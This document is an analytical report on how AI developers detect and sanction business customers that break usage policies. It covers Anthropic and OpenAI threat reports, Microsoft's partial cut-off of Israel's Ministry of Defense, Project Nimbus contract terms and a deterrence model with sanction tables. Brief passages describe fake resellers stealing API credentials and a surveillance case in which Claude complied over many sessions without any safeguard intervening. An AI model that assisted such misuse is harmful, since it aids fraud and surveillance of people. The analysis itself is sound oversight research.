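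Suspending a customer whose key was stolen is a poor remedy because it shuts down the customer's product as well as the thief's access. Cancelling the stolen key and issuing a new one does much less damage. Under the seven-day replacement rule in Anthropic's cyber programme, a stolen key would have been useless within a week unless the thief could also take the new one. Anthropic does not enforce such a rule in advance for ordinary customers.

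Fake resellers are another source of stolen access. One group offered cheap Claude subscriptions, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their Anthropic credentials, which it then sold to other resellers. A company that bought from this group could have had other people's violations recorded on its own account.

### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI publishes its cases in smaller batches. In June 2026, its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. One group blamed new data centres for rising electricity bills. In August, OpenAI banned accounts that scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, were using for romance and investment fraud, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

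Two later cases involved fake institutions. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Russian users who promoted a think tank, some of whose supposed researchers said they had no connection with it. On 8 October, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators had set up a research centre under an invented identity and hired people in Latin America. OpenAI thinks those employees believed the centre was real.

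A front like that could be hard to detect through checks on business customers, because it has a website, publications and staff who will honestly confirm that they work there.

Being cut off by one developer may not disrupt such groups much. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages of their work, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts. They can also persist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a message from an investment-scam network that OpenAI had already reported in 2025. OpenAI's tip about Kenya suggests that developers could partly address these problems by telling each other whom they have banned. Anthropic found a single operator there who had used the same template to produce fake grassroots posts for politicians and advertising for shops.

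### Named customers

Very few suspensions of identifiable businesses have become public. The best known began when an outside group, the US consumer organization PIRG, tested toys with built-in chatbots in November 2025. A teddy bear called Kumma, made by FoloToy and running on an OpenAI model, told the testers where to find knives and matches and talked about sex. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy withdrew its toys for a safety review.

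The bear was back on sale within a couple of weeks. Reporters found OpenAI models among the options in its settings, so FoloToy seems to have regained access. This is a mixed example of enforcement. OpenAI acted within days and FoloToy reviewed its product, but the toy was already on sale to families when PIRG bought one. Children's conversations with the toy pass through OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could have noticed the problem first.

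In January 2024, OpenAI closed the account of Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips for his supporters. The Washington Post had reported on the bot shortly before, and OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited political campaigning. Microsoft also acted after press reports when it restricted services to an Israeli military unit in 2025.

Anthropic has cut off competitors on its own initiative. In August 2025 it withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools, but it promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. It reportedly took action against xAI in January 2026. Both disputes had little to do with protecting the public.

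Less famous businesses have been locked out too. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a programming site, refers to recent reports of a company losing access to Claude across its whole organisation, and argues that access, appeals and billing aren't always coordinated. The post is weak evidence, but the complaint is plausible, because a customer who can't log in may find it hard to appeal or even to stop paying.

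This pattern partly reflects which cases become public. A company that loses access to a model has no reason to announce it, and the developer usually treats the customer relationship as confidential. A warning that worked would never become public. There may therefore be many more suspensions of ordinary businesses than the public cases suggest. Nearly all the public cases are ones that a journalist, a campaign group or a competitor commented on.

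### How much developers disclose

For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford researchers scored ten leading developers on what they make public. According to figures reported by Klyman, all ten published their rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

The average overall transparency score on the same index fell to about 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. The researchers revised their questions in between, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. What happens to a model after release, including who uses it and with what effect, was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

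Anthropic's threat reports are an improvement on 2023. Anthropic names companies, gives counts and admits failures in its September report. In one Chinese surveillance case, for example, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. But Anthropic chose the cases, made the attributions and judged its own response. The report would look much the same whether Anthropic was catching half of the serious violators or one in a hundred.

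The law requires more detail about consumer services than about business ones. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers how the company detects violations and handles user reports, but only for certain features of Claude.ai, its own chat product. The report does not cover, for example, a company that uses Claude through the API to screen job applicants.

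## Audit rights and investigations after an accusation

A developer can't tell from a customer's traffic whether a doctor checked a dose or a recruiter read an application. It has to ask the customer, inspect the customer's records, or wait for someone else to report a problem. Standard contracts mostly provide for asking the customer. The best-documented investigation of a large customer, Microsoft's review of its business with Israel's Ministry of Defense, made progress only after journalists published what insiders had told them.

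### Who can inspect whom

The standard business terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud don't give the developer a general right to audit how customers use its models. Anthropic's terms come closest by requiring customers to answer reasonable questions, which the other two don't expressly require. Large customers may have negotiated different terms, but those contracts are private.

Developers that release their weights need audit rights most, because they receive no traffic. Meta's Llama 3 licence lets the company end the agreement over a breach but doesn't let it inspect anything.

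Customers have the right to inspect vendors much more often than vendors have the right to inspect customers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for a customer must allow audits by the customer or by an auditor the customer appoints. EU banks must also secure inspection rights over suppliers whose technology supports their important functions. These rights exist because the vendor holds the customer's data and could lose or misuse it. In practice, large vendors usually provide reports by independent auditors, because they can't host inspections by thousands of customers. A Dutch bank can therefore demand evidence of how an AI developer protects its prompts, but the developer can, at best, ask how the bank uses the model's answers.

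### What makes a software licence audit work

Software companies such as Oracle and Microsoft have long written audit rights into their business licences, mainly to check that customers have paid for everything they use. If an engineering firm buys 1,000 licences for a design program at $400 each and an auditor finds the program on 1,300 computers, the firm owes $120,000 for the other 300, and the contract may add a surcharge or the cost of the audit. The auditor needs a price list and a count of installations from the firm's computers, and doesn't have to judge the firm's motives. Sellers also have a good reason to keep auditing, because they make money when an audit finds unpaid use.

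A few usage rules are nearly as easy to check because they concern settings, such as whether a safety filter is on or whether a security firm replaces its keys every week. Software can verify some of these settings without an auditor.

The human-review rule is much harder to check. The developer would first have to require a recruitment firm to log who reviewed each rejection, when, and whether the reviewer changed anything. An auditor could then check a small random sample. If the firm had skipped review for one rejection in ten, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). But the log would also include rejections that a manager approved in two seconds, and the contract would have to specify whether that counts as review.

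The developer would also need to set a price for each breach, because it loses no fees when the firm skips a review and so has nothing to bill for. A contract could fix a sum per missed review, though a US court might refuse to enforce it if it looked like a penalty rather than a fair estimate of the loss. Even then, the developer would be paying auditors to find fault with a customer that pays its bills, which is probably the main reason nobody has copied the software industry here.

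### Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defense

The Microsoft case mostly concerned cloud storage, though it also involved AI services such as translation, so it is an imperfect test of a model's usage policy. But Microsoft held the ministry to its ordinary Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct, and it had to investigate a powerful customer without reading that customer's files, a problem a model developer could easily face too.

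In early 2025, several news outlets reported on Microsoft's sales to the Israeli military. In February, the Associated Press (AP) used internal Microsoft data to show that the military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It also reported that the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile the results of mass surveillance (AP, *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, SecurityWeek).

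Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. Between them they interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

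On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published a much more specific accusation, from a joint investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters had 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, plus leaked Microsoft documents, which suggested that by July Microsoft held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

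Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Several others defended the project, saying it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft said it had never known about the surveillance and that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity. After publication, the army denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data.

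Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which brought in technical consultants. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled the ministry's subscriptions to some storage and AI services.

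Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages were enough to contradict the army's denial, even though the investigators never opened the ministry's files. A developer that could only send questions would have had nothing to compare the denial with.

Microsoft also gave the ministry's representatives an opportunity to show that their use of the disabled services complied with the terms, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company doesn't say whether they offered anything.

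Microsoft kept most of its relationship with the Israeli military. Smith said the decision didn't affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft wouldn't tell the AP whether the affected unit was Unit 8200, or how it would stop the military from moving the same work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Hossam Nasr, a former employee and an organiser of the protest group No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision a significant win but said Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services for one unit.

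### Where the recordings went

The customer had plenty of warning, since 50 days passed between the Guardian's report and Microsoft's announcement. Moving 11,500 terabytes in that time takes an average of about 21 gigabits per second, a heavy load but well within a large cloud customer's capacity.

ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft Disables Cloud Services for Israeli Intel Unit Citing Surveillance Misuse* cites unnamed sources who say Unit 8200 began moving the data to Amazon Web Services within days of the August article. ComplexDiscovery is a trade publication that uses AI tools in its writing, so this is weak support on its own. Microsoft, citing public reporting, says only that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing platform. Neither account includes confirmation from Amazon.

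Israeli officials also played down the effect. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli news reports in which military officials said the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data first. An official told the AP that the army's operations had suffered no damage, though officials had an obvious reason to say so. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an Israel Democracy Institute op-ed, argued instead that the termination had already affected signals intelligence.

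A US criminal case has since complicated the claim that everything was safe. Prosecutors have charged Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, over the October 7 attack, and their evidence includes six phone recordings supplied by Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet. *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, published by The Yeshiva World in October 2026, cites a court document in which a Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt authentication of the recordings.

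This doesn't prove that the backup failed. The Shin Bet is a separate agency from Unit 8200, and it may have good copies but lack the original files that a court would want to examine. The story also comes from only one small outlet. Still, if the filing is accurate, the cut-off had a real effect, and part of the harm was to a prosecution that had nothing to do with storing millions of civilians' calls. Much of the surveillance data most likely moved to another host.

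Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) describes a complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator that cites Microsoft employees' allegations that the company itself helped remove evidence of the surveillance from its European data centres. Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reports that the regulator confirmed it was assessing the complaint.

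If a provider announces an investigation and reviews the case carefully, it gets better evidence, but the customer has weeks to leave. Suspending the customer quickly prevents this, but the provider then has to act on weak evidence.

### What happened in 2026

Microsoft kept investigating, and Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from May 2026, reports that a team from head office travelled to Israel and looked at military units besides Unit 8200. The team also examined a claim that local managers hadn't been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Alon Haimovich, who ran Microsoft Israel, and several managers in its governance department left the company, and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management.

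Microsoft's announcement was quite different from Globes' account. The National (2026) reported that Microsoft said Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth, while No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of concealing its actions. Microsoft declined to comment on Globes' account.

By early June, Covington had finished its work with the same factual findings as in September, and Microsoft had published its own summary of the affair rather than a report by Covington. In the summary, Microsoft doesn't mention the departures in Israel or any findings about other units.

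The summary sets out five changes:

- a stricter review before Microsoft signs national-security contracts
- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US
- periodic reviews of the policies and how they apply when circumstances change
- more guidance for staff on acceptable use
- new ways for employees to raise concerns, including a form called "Trusted Technology Review" that accepts anonymous reports

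All five concern Microsoft's own staff and procedures. None gives Microsoft a right to audit a customer, although the first could prevent some bad contracts.

Microsoft's business with the ministry is shrinking, but mostly because defence units are moving to other providers. Globes reports that they have already moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, which hold Nimbus, Israel's main government cloud contract. That leaves Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. Globes also reports that Microsoft's contract is due for renewal at the end of 2026 and that both sides want to continue on a smaller scale.

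On 7 December 2026 the campaign group Ekō and the Dutch organisation The Rights Forum also accused Microsoft in a complaint to the Dutch data protection authority, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). As in 2025, the evidence came from an insider who took it outside the company. The groups submitted internal documents from a Microsoft whistleblower, which reportedly link data at the company's Dutch site to a smartphone app that the Israeli government runs and Palestinians use. The regulator can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide turnover for some violations.

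### Why Microsoft didn't find it first

Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and said that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers. This is largely true. A bill for thousands of terabytes looks the same whether the customer is storing phone calls, satellite images or old payroll files, so the bill alone gives no reason to investigate. Once someone has accused the customer of storing phone calls in the Netherlands, an investigator can look for a large quantity of storage there and find it.

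But it is only a partial explanation, because some of the evidence came from Microsoft's own leaked documents. These documents described daily contact between its engineers and Unit 8200 and estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that it was "pretty clear" what the files were.

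The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, reaches a similar conclusion in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026). It argues that the first review failed because the best-informed people told investigators the least. Some of the engineers were veterans of Unit 8200. Employees who hold a foreign government's security clearance may also be legally barred from telling head office what they have seen, which could be why Microsoft is now looking at clearances.

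The privacy rule prevented Microsoft from reading the files, but it didn't prevent anyone from asking the engineers what they were building. Staff who help a large customer install a model often know far more about its purpose than a classifier can detect, so AI developers need to hear from them before a newspaper does. IHRB notes that Microsoft acted in response to journalism, not criticism from its own staff. Microsoft's new reporting form could help, but employees will remember that more than a dozen colleagues lost their jobs or faced arrest after the protests.

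Relying on leaks also works only for certain customers. Military surveillance attracts reporters, whistleblowers and shareholders. (Sixty investors wrote to Microsoft about customers' misuse of AI in July 2025, before the Guardian's story.) A recruitment agency that skips its human reviews is unlikely to attract any of them.

### Should the provider be able to read the content?

Microsoft's reason for not looking at customers' files is that customers wouldn't otherwise trust it. Hospitals, law firms and tax offices store other people's secrets on Azure, and if Microsoft could open one customer's files because of a newspaper article, it could open everyone's. Governments would be especially reluctant to store sensitive data with a foreign company that could do this.

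Privacy law is also a stronger barrier to surprise searches than to negotiated inspections. Under the GDPR, a provider processing personal data for a customer may generally handle it only on the customer's documented instructions. Searching the customer's files for breaches of the provider's own policy probably falls outside those instructions, but a contract could include an agreed inspection among them.

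Microsoft reads some customer content, such as flagged prompts on Azure's OpenAI service. Smith said only that it doesn't access content "in this type of investigation". Customers of the OpenAI service, unlike storage customers, accepted monitoring when they signed up. A model developer is therefore in a better position to investigate than a storage provider, at least for customers without zero data retention.

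Critics answer that a ban does little if the company imposing it has promised not to look at its customers' data. ComplexDiscovery describes the customer's control over its own data as a blind spot in which surveillance can go undetected. Microsoft invoked its customer's privacy, but the people in the recordings also had privacy rights, which the complaints in Ireland and the Netherlands seek to defend under data protection law.

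Human Rights Watch (2025), together with Amnesty International and other groups, called for further due diligence and urged Microsoft to suspend business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military. A provider can do much of this without reading customers' files. For example, before building a custom storage area for an intelligence service, it could require a written description of what the service will keep there, and refuse if the answer is vague. If the description proved false, a later suspension would at least be easier to justify.

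Berger raises a different worry, that a private company's judgment becomes the effective check on a state's intelligence work. Microsoft's intervention was useful because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer on national security, but it isn't obvious where such a power stops. Berger asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself, should also worry about governments using Word or Excel for it. Security agencies may respond by avoiding foreign providers altogether. The worry is greater when the provider can't see the content, because it is acting on circumstantial evidence against a customer that may have a lawful explanation it can't share.

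### Independent auditors

An independent auditor could solve part of this problem. The customer would show its records to an outside firm bound to secrecy, and the developer would receive only the firm's conclusion, for example that 28 of 30 sampled rejections had a proper review. The developer would then have better evidence than the customer's assurance, without seeing the customer's data. Large vendors already use independent reports in a similar way to satisfy their customers' audit rights.

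In Microsoft's 2025 review, a law firm chosen by Microsoft examined Microsoft's records rather than the ministry's, so it wasn't an independent audit of the customer. Microsoft also says that outside experts typically carry out its formal human rights impact assessments, but those cover risks in its own business and products. No major AI developer appears to use independent auditors to check whether business customers follow its usage policy. Anthropic accepts outside accreditation from security firms that apply to its cyber programme, but this is evidence of a firm's credentials before it gets access, not of what it does afterwards.

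Such audits would suit banks and hospitals best, because they already admit auditors and inspectors, keep detailed records and could manage one more check. An audit might cost a small software company more than it pays for the model. Auditors would see only the systems that the customer put in scope, so a company that was breaking the policy could pass by showing them a different product. Intelligence services would be even harder to audit, because the auditors would need security clearances from the government they were inspecting.

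## Whether the threat of being cut off deters

A developer can learn from audits, questions and leaks that a customer has broken a rule. Whether the risk of being caught deters the customer depends on how the developer would respond and how badly the customer needs the model.

### A simple model of the threat

Let G be what a deployer gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that the developer notices, q the chance that the developer then acts, and L the deployer's loss from losing access. On average, breaking the rule pays when

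G > p × q × L

Suppose a recruitment firm would save $2 million by letting a model reject applicants without human review, and would lose $10 million if the developer cut it off. To deter the firm, the chance that the developer notices the breach and acts on it must be at least 20%, which a 50% chance of noticing and a 40% chance of then acting would just meet. If a second supplier reduced the firm's loss to $3 million, the combined chance would have to reach 67%, so even a developer that always acted would have to notice two in three breaches. If the loss fell below $2 million, even perfect enforcement wouldn't deter the firm.

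All of these figures are assumptions, and no developer publishes the data needed to estimate p or q for its business customers. In the earlier example of four steps that each succeed 70% of the time, p covers noticing the violation and q covers both judging it and imposing the consequence, so p × q is about 0.34. The firm's expected loss would then be $3.4 million if it had one supplier, which would deter it, but only about $1 million if it had two, which would not.

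The gain also grows for as long as the breach goes on. If the $2 million is a yearly saving and the developer takes three years to notice, the firm has saved $6 million by the time it loses the model. Often, the person who breaks the rule doesn't bear the loss. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections unread saves an afternoon, but it is the firm that loses the model, so the threat affects the recruiter only if managers take it seriously enough to check.

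The model leaves out reputation and law. To add them, let r be the chance that the public learns of the breach, R the business the firm would then lose, s the chance that a court or regulator penalises it, and F what that would cost. The firm now gains only if

G > p × q × L + r × R + s × F

Take the firm with two suppliers and set p × q at 0.2, which makes the threat of a cut-off worth $0.6 million. A 5% chance of losing $10 million in business adds $0.5 million, and a 5% chance of a $20 million legal bill adds $1 million. The total is $2.1 million, so the firm just about has reason to comply, and the developer's threat supplies less than a third of that reason. (The terms overlap in practice, because bad press can prompt a suspension, as it did for the toy maker FoloToy.)

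If the law doesn't require the human review, the legal part of the total mostly disappears, leaving $1.1 million, and the firm gains by breaking the rule. Developers' policies add the most where they go further than the law, but those are the cases where the customer has the least to fear from anyone besides the developer.

### What a customer would lose

Many companies already use several models. Messer's *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026) reports that the share of enterprises running three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. The technology company F5 found that organisations rely on seven models on average, and that 52% chain or orchestrate several of them (International Business Times, *The AI World Keeps Shifting*, 2026). But a bank that writes code with one model and summarises phone calls with another may not be able to replace one with the other.

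Replacing a model usually takes weeks. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% said more than a month, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. Some companies went back to the old model, which a company that had been cut off couldn't do. These figures cover only swaps that companies chose to make, and some companies that expected a harder job presumably never tried.

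About 70% of executives in an IBM survey said it would be difficult to change their main AI vendor or model, according to クラウド Watch's *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査* (2026).

The loss also depends on whether the customer has built on the developer's other tools. In VentureBeat's August survey, 69% of the 75 enterprises that used OpenAI's tools for building AI agents named them as their main platform, compared with 38% of the 45 that used Anthropic's equivalent (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The samples are small, but they suggest that losing OpenAI's platform would more often mean rebuilding the whole system than losing Anthropic's would. A company that only sends requests to Claude through another company's platform may just need to retest its prompts.

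Lost earnings probably cost a suspended customer more than the engineering work of switching models. Suppose the recruitment firm's product earns $1.5 million a week, and 30 engineers need six weeks to move it to another model, at a cost of about $1 million. If the product is down throughout, the firm loses another $9 million, for the total of $10 million in the example. If a tested backup takes over most of the work on the first day, lost earnings might be $2 million and the total $3 million. A customer worried about suspension would therefore do better to keep a second model running than to make its code easier to move.

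Companies also have reasons unrelated to usage policies to avoid depending on one model supplier. In Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Michael Levine, the finance chief of Fireblocks, says "you can't make a three- or five-year bet" on one supplier because a rival could leap ahead. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst profile, notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. It also cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Customers that prepare to switch suppliers for these reasons also become harder to deter with the threat of being cut off.

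Moving to another big developer doesn't free a customer from the rules, since OpenAI also forbids automating high-stakes decisions without human review. Switching to a model with downloadable weights is a more complete escape. Sacra reports that American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on US machines with zero data retention. Cursor, a coding tool that also sells access to Claude, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model. A customer that leaves for an open model has a smaller L, and if it hosts the model itself, no developer monitors it. The companies most likely to switch to an open model over a policy dispute are those that intend to keep breaking the rule.

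L is close to zero for someone with a throwaway account. The operators who copied Claude for Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, so even a high p and a high q did little to discourage them.

### Whether the developer would act

Cutting off a customer costs the developer that customer's fees, and customers differ enormously in size. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. They averaged about $2.2 million each, or 1/16,000 of Anthropic's total revenue, so losing one of average size would barely affect the company's finances.

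The five largest customers, by contrast, supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $1.7 billion each. Concentration has fallen since 2025, when two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of revenue, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which cites Reuters' account of a draft share prospectus. Anthropic hasn't named the two, but some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Both products let their users choose among several developers' models. If the guess is right, Anthropic's biggest customers in 2025 were also among the best prepared to do without it, so L and q were low for the same companies.

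Large customers can also threaten to cut their usage or leave. Many of Anthropic's contracts let them do so with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whatever happens (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future spending, less than Anthropic had earned in the previous three months. Anthropic is trying to move businesses to multi-year deals with minimum spending that they can't cancel. Those deals would make it harder for a customer to leave over a warning, but they would also give Anthropic a guaranteed income to protect.

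Losing a customer costs a developer more when its computing costs are fixed, because it loses the fees but still pays for the computers. This matters less when computing power is scarce. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so it could probably have sold a banned customer's share to someone else or rented less.

The best evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue is in its own share prospectus. Anthropic estimates there that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion in revenue given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The estimate covers what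 these customers paid before Anthropic limited or ended their access, so Anthropic did act against accounts that were worth a lot of money. It expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September, and warned investors that this could slow its growth.

But the figure also shows that the threat of being cut off hadn't deterred these customers, and that Anthropic collected a great deal of money from them before it acted. It counts only the violators that Anthropic found, and Anthropic doesn't identify them. They could be mostly unauthorised resellers and companies in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, in which case the figure would be very weak evidence of how Anthropic treats a bank that skips its human reviews.

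Developers also hesitate to cut off a customer when doing so would harm innocent people. The customers that depend most on a model therefore have the most to lose from a cutoff (the largest L) but are often the least likely to face one (the smallest q). Suppose the firm behind the warfarin tool would lose $10 million if Anthropic cut it off, but Anthropic would do so after only 10% of the breaches it noticed because 40 hospitals use the tool. A marketing agency would lose only $3 million, but Anthropic would cut it off half the time. If Anthropic notices half of all breaches, the expected loss is $500,000 for the medical firm and $750,000 for the agency, so the threat deters the medical firm less even though its mistakes could kill someone. The US military's dependence on Claude creates the same problem on a larger scale.

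Developers may also worry about being sued for wrongful termination. Under Anthropic's standard terms this risk looks small, because Anthropic can suspend on a reasonable belief and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A large customer with its own negotiated contract could have a better case, or could ask a court to restore its access, as Alexi did against Fastcase. In the earlier illustration, about a quarter of the flags that survived human review were still wrong, so a developer could suspend a customer by mistake. A wrongly suspended bank is more likely to take legal action than a start-up, so this worry lowers q mainly for large customers, whose fees already lower it.

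### Contracts that remove the threat

A customer with enough bargaining power can insist on a contract that rules out suspension. OpenAI's terms for US federal agencies partly do this, since they no longer list a policy violation as a ground for suspending service. The Project Nimbus contract reportedly restricts suspension much more.

Google and Amazon signed this $1.2 billion contract in 2021 to supply the Israeli government, including its military, with cloud computing and AI services. In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. According to their investigation, Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that tried would face legal action and heavy financial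 penalties. In the model's terms, q is close to zero, so how much Israel would lose and how much the companies can see no longer matter.

The ministry's analysis of the deal mentions three limits on use: Israel must not break its own law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Israeli officials had worried that foreign courts would order the companies to cut off service, or that employees and shareholders would pressure them to do so.

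The investigation also describes a clause covering cases where a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret. The company would alert Israel by sending it a small payment based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and Amazon said it had no process for getting round confidentiality orders.

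Google also disputes the wider account. A spokesperson said the company had been very clear about the terms of service and acceptable-use policy that govern Nimbus, that nothing had changed, and that the report was another attempt to "falsely imply otherwise". Google declined to comment on which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it doesn't discuss customers without their consent and can't see customers' workloads. The Finance Ministry said the agreements were confidential but confirmed that both companies are under "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

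Earlier reporting makes Google's position harder to accept. In December 2024, The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* cited a 63-page overview of the contract from the Israeli government's procurement site, under which "Adjusted Terms of Service" are the only terms that apply. In December 2020, before Google won the deal, one of its lawyers had warned executives that the company would have to accept a non-negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government. The lawyer also warned that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages over breaches of the permitted uses.

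The adjusted terms are secret, so outsiders can't compare them with Google's ordinary ones. Google's latest statement could be literally true if the policy that "governs" Nimbus is the adjusted one. That reading doesn't fit what Google told Wired and Time in 2024, that Israeli ministries agree to its terms, for which it pointed to the public versions. Two separate sets of documents suggest that Google gave up its usual power to enforce its policy, and Google hasn't said what is wrong in either.

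Another document that The Intercept saw covers the Google-hosted marketplace where Israeli agencies get other companies' software. It excludes restrictions "of any kind", including rules on permitted use. If an AI developer sold its model there, its own usage policy might not apply either, even though the developer had never negotiated with Israel.

Google and Amazon won the contract over Microsoft, reportedly in part because they were willing to accept these conditions. If so, suppliers were competing partly on how little they would enforce. Microsoft's partial cut-off in 2025 may have had a limited effect partly because the recordings were reportedly headed to Amazon, where the contract apparently protected Israel from another cut-off. Amazon and Google could still decline to extend the deal after its first seven years, if the contract allows it.

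### Smaller penalties

Instead of terminating a customer's access, a developer can send a warning, throttle the account (limit how many requests it can make), or withdraw one feature. Each of these hurts the customer less than termination, but the developer may be much more willing to use it. The table compares the sanctions for one customer. All its numbers are assumptions, including that the developer notices half of all breaches.

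| Sanction | Customer's loss | Chance that the developer uses it | Expected loss to the customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | $50,000 | 90% | $22,500 |
| Throttling | $1 million | 60% | $300,000 |
| Withdrawal of one feature | $3 million | 40% | $600,000 |
| Termination | $10 million | 5% | $250,000 |

In this example, the customer has more to fear from losing one feature than from losing all access. If termination were the only threat, a breach that saved the customer $400,000 would be worth committing, but the threat of withdrawing a feature would deter it. None of the four threats would deter a customer that stood to gain $2 million.

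Developers would probably use a smaller penalty more often than a cutoff. With a smaller penalty, the customer keeps paying for the rest of the service. The developer needs less evidence, because it can reverse a mistaken throttle the same day, whereas a customer that was wrongly cut off and spent six weeks moving to a competitor may never return. Fewer innocent users suffer, and the customer has less reason to sue or leave. Anthropic does use milder sanctions, since its estimate of revenue from violators covers accounts whose access it limited as well as those it closed, but it hasn't published how often.

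A developer can also match some smaller penalties to the breach. Suppose a recruitment firm says that five people review its rejections. If each can properly read 60 applications a day, the developer could cap the firm at 300 a day. The firm could still skip the reviews, but it would gain much less because it could no longer process applications faster than its reviewers can read them. The cap therefore reduces G even if the developer never finds out what the reviewers do.

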